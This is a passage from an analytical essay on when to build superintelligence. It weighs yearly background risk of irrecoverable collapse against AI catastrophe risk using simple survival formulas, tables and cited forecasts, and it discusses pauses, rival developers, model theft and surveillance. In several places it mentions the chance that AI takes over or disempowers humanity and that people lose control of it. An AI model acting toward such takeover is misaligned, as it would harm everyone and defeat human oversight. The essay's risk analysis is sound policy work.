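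Aschenbrenner's economic model supports haste for a different reason. Faster growth may raise the risk for a while, but it brings forward the time when people can afford much more safety. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the background risk that builds up during a delay with the one-time risk of introducing AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

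Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and on that view the background risk is nearly irrelevant. Bostrom says they still seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

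Kemp agrees that the present course is dangerous but recommends restraint. He told Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, that 5,000 years of history point to self-termination as the most likely outcome. His remedies, according to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, include regulating AI and nuclear weapons and curbing the political power of the rich. He also says that arms races help make societies fragile. If he is right, racing to build superintelligence in order to end the danger would increase it.

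### The cost of one more year

Let h be the yearly risk, from causes other than AI, of a loss from which humanity could never recover. Let p(T) be the chance that AI ends in catastrophe if people introduce it after a delay of T years. If success removes the other risks, as the time-of-perils view assumes, the chance of a good outcome is

exp(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the delay, and the second is the chance that AI then turns out well. One more year of delay helps when it lowers p by more than

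h × (1 − p)

Binder's model gives essentially the same rule, which is to wait as long as the proportional rate of safety improvement exceeds the rate at which background risk accumulates.

Suppose p is 20 percent and h is 0.1 percent a year. The threshold is 0.08 percentage points, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk from 20 percent to below 19.92 percent. A ten-year delay that halved the AI risk would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 89 percent.

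Other values of h give other thresholds:

| Source of h | Risk per year | Drop in p needed per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on natural extinction | 0.001% | 0.0009 |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 0.008% | 0.006 |
| Ciliberti's empires, if 10% of endings were permanent | 0.034% | 0.027 |
| Experts in the same tournament, without AI | 0.04% | 0.03 |
| Ord, without AI | 0.07% | 0.055 |
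| Illustration above | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Ciliberti's empires, all endings | 0.34% | 0.27 |

The figures for forecasters come from subtracting each group's estimate for AI from its total, which is only approximate because the estimates are medians.

The rate for all of Ciliberti's empires overstates the harm from delay, because an empire can end without any lasting loss to humanity. If only one in ten collapses is counted as permanent, the threshold falls to 0.027 points. The 10 percent is an assumption, but it is close to MacAskill's estimates of the chance that people could not rebuild. Even the lower figure probably overstates the harm, because it treats the fall of one empire as a global collapse.

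All these thresholds are far smaller than the uncertainty about p, which nobody can estimate to within a tenth of a percentage point. In practice, the historical record therefore matters little unless delay would leave AI about equally safe. Delay is usually worth the added background risk if it makes AI even slightly safer, and it is harmful if it makes AI more dangerous, however stable civilization is.

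The argument for haste is stronger against very long delays. With h at 0.1 percent and p at 20 percent, a delay of more than 223 years would lower the chance of a good outcome even if it made AI perfectly safe. With h at the rate for all empires, the limit is 66 years.

The background risk could also rise during a delay. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival powers until they go to war. If these dangers raised h to 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 0.8 percentage points, and more delays would fail to meet it. But if a successful AI removed only half the background risk, delay would add half as much risk, since people would face the other half anyway.

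### Counting people who are alive now

The model above covers only humanity's long-term prospects, so it leaves out everyone who would die of ordinary causes during a delay. Bostrom's paper is limited to the interests of people who already exist, and for them these deaths are the main harm of delay.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence now had a chance x of killing everyone, it would raise average life expectancy when

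(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

In Bostrom's analysis of delay, people who wait face a background death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the 0.1 percent used for h above. At that rate, if the AI risk is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. The next table shows the results of his formula and the long-term model when the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by the same proportion each year.

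| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Best delay for long-term survival | Best delay for present life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | None |
| 5% | 46 years | None |
| 10% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 20% | 17 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 2.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone concerned with long-term survival would wait to launch AI until the risk was about 1 percent, while someone maximizing the life expectancy of people alive today would launch at nearly 19 percent. Binder points out that leaders who care mostly about their own survival therefore have reason to accept larger gambles than are good for humanity. A safety technique that made AI somewhat less dangerous might then persuade them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

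Bostrom's refinements change the length of these delays but not the overall pattern. Giving less weight to distant years of life lengthens the delay, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that people are impatient to reach it. Risk aversion also lengthens it. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. People's preferences may differ. Häggström, who is 58, is more concerned that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

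This case for haste rests on ordinary mortality and the hope of curing aging, and very little on the risk of collapse. It also depends on excluding future generations. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that when they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyze timing from that perspective, but left it for later work that might never be done. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently his, adds that he would not endorse the narrower perspective all things considered.

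### When a pause would help most

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work. He supposes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. On this schedule, he argues, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it fully.

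A pause at that stage would also allow tests. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time, so it passes three in a row 51 percent of the time. A system with a 10 percent risk passes all three 73 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk does so less than 1 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They are still useful if developers will wait when a system fails.

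Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a serious problem with waiting until the last stage to slow down. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argued that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed using it, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The company could then lose the ability to slow down when it most needed to. He wants companies to pause algorithmic improvements now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if development continues at full speed.

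Bostrom assumed his schedule rather than measuring it, and Christiano disputes its most important part. If companies cannot keep a finished system secure, the months that should bring the greatest gains in safety could become the most dangerous.

### Rivals who do not wait

The delay model assumes that one decision-maker controls when AI arrives. In reality, a developer who waits may lose the lead to a more careless one. Let s be the chance that a rival gets there first during the delay, and let q be the chance that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome becomes

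exp(−hT) × [(1 − s) × (1 − p(T)) + s × (1 − q)]

Suppose a two-year pause would cut a careful developer's risk from 20 to 15 percent, while a rival's system would carry a 40 percent risk. Without background risk, the pause reduces the overall risk if the rival has less than a 20 percent chance of finishing its system first. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year lowers that limit only to 19 percent. In this example, the behavior of rivals matters far more than the stability of civilization.

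The simplest answer is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates any current lead is only a few months. A longer pause would need cooperation between competitors, and probably between the United States and China. He suggests both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

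Some industry leaders now support a slowdown. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slowing improvements in AI capabilities, placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Ferguson, a historian, is skeptical and considers sudden agreement a bad sign for rational decision-making.

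### Whether a halt would last and what it would achieve

A permanent halt to AI development would have to survive changes of government, and the record of past states is discouraging. If five countries had to enforce a ban for 50 years, and each had the same yearly chance of ending as Ciliberti's empires, there would be a 43 percent chance that all five lasted that long. Modern states are safer from conquest, and a successor can take over a predecessor's treaties, as Russia did after the Soviet Union broke up. But a government can also abandon a treaty without collapsing. People who cite history to show that civilization cannot last should be equally doubtful that a ban would last.

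Stronger enforcement would make a ban last longer but create a different danger. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced systems, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that banning AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state." His objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause in which inspectors watch a few very large data centers. As computers improve, developers could train dangerous systems on ordinary equipment, so a long ban would require much more intrusive surveillance.

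A temporary halt might also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares launching AGI to stepping into cold water, because a swimmer can keep deciding to wait another minute. Competition would normally end this procrastination, but an international body with full control over timing would have no competitors.

According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), when the American senator demanded an immediate halt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" He argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. Bostrom describes some ways this could happen. A pause might move development into military or secret programs, or replace real safety work with paperwork. If computers and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended, before society had time to adapt to weaker systems.

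A one-year halt could easily lower p by more than the 0.08-point threshold if researchers used the time to test systems, secure them against theft and learn how to control them. If they instead lost funding and access to advanced models, p might stay the same or rise. Supporters of a halt therefore need to explain what people would do with the time, but the threshold is low enough that a fairly modest plan would be sufficient if rivals also stopped.

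### How soon AI might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the second half of the century. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

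Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason for moving the dates forward was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November 2026. They now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A forecast that changes so much in three months should be treated with caution, but their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out any further acceleration, still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

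The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expects much slower progress. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 percent chance of reaching it by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

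This standard is lower than surpassing top experts, so the panel disagrees with the AI Futures Project by more than the dates suggest. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. It may also have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

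Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two groups. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI could keep making large research advances with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and he thinks it is too early to pause. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire begins with pausing too early, since people who saw no benefit might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent and expects people to lose control of AI if companies do not slow down substantially.

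The next table compares these dates with two background risks, counting from the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Year | Chance of irrecoverable loss first, at 0.1% a year | Chance that an empire ends first, at 0.34% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Erdil, full automation | 2040 | 1.4% | 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | 2.1% | 7% |
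| LEAP experts, AGI | 2050 | 2.4% | 8% |
| LEAP experts, 75 percent chance of AGI | 2065 | 3.8% | 12% |

The latest of these dates is 39 years away, while the empires Ciliberti studied lasted 298 years on average. If collapses occur at historical rates, advanced AI will very probably arrive before one could prevent it, whichever forecast is right. A ten-year halt would make little difference to this. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, the halt would delay it to about 2037, which is still earlier than Erdil expects it without a halt.

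If Christiano is right, the risk from AI is much larger over the same period. He puts the chance that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. A 10 percent risk is 100 times the yearly background risk in the table, though a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. If the longer forecasts are right, researchers have decades to reduce p without a pause, so stopping now is less urgent.

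### Measures that help at any speed

Some precautions are useful whether AI arrives next year or in 2065, because they lower the annual background risk, h. With an AI risk of 20 percent and h at 0.1 percent, halving h would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.9 percentage points if AI arrived in 2050. Cutting the AI risk from 20 to 19 percent would have about the same effect. If AI arrived at the end of 2027, halving h would add only 0.04 points.

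Food reserves like India's are among the easiest measures to justify. For a disaster as long as a nuclear winter, governments would also need plans to grow hardier crops and share the remaining food.

Preserving knowledge would make a collapse less likely to be permanent. If the risk of global collapse were 0.5 percent a year and people could rebuild 90 percent of the time, the risk of permanent collapse would be 0.05 percent a year. Raising the chance of rebuilding to 95 percent would halve that risk, even if collapse became no less likely. Manuals and seed banks could help, especially if people practiced using them.

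Backup power, manual controls and a choice of suppliers reduce dependence on single systems, which would make a global collapse less likely. The same applies to AI. If most banks, ports and power companies relied on one model, a single fault or attack could disable them all at once, and people might be unable to switch the model off without causing the same disruption.

Protecting AI models from theft is also useful on any timetable, because a company that has lost control of its model cannot choose to wait. Better detection of new diseases and stronger defenses against cyberattacks would limit the harm that systems well short of superintelligence could do during a pause. These measures would also lower the background risk, so a smaller reduction in AI risk would justify a delay. If the background risk were 0.05 percent a year, another year of work would need to lower the AI risk by only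 0.04 percentage points to be justified.
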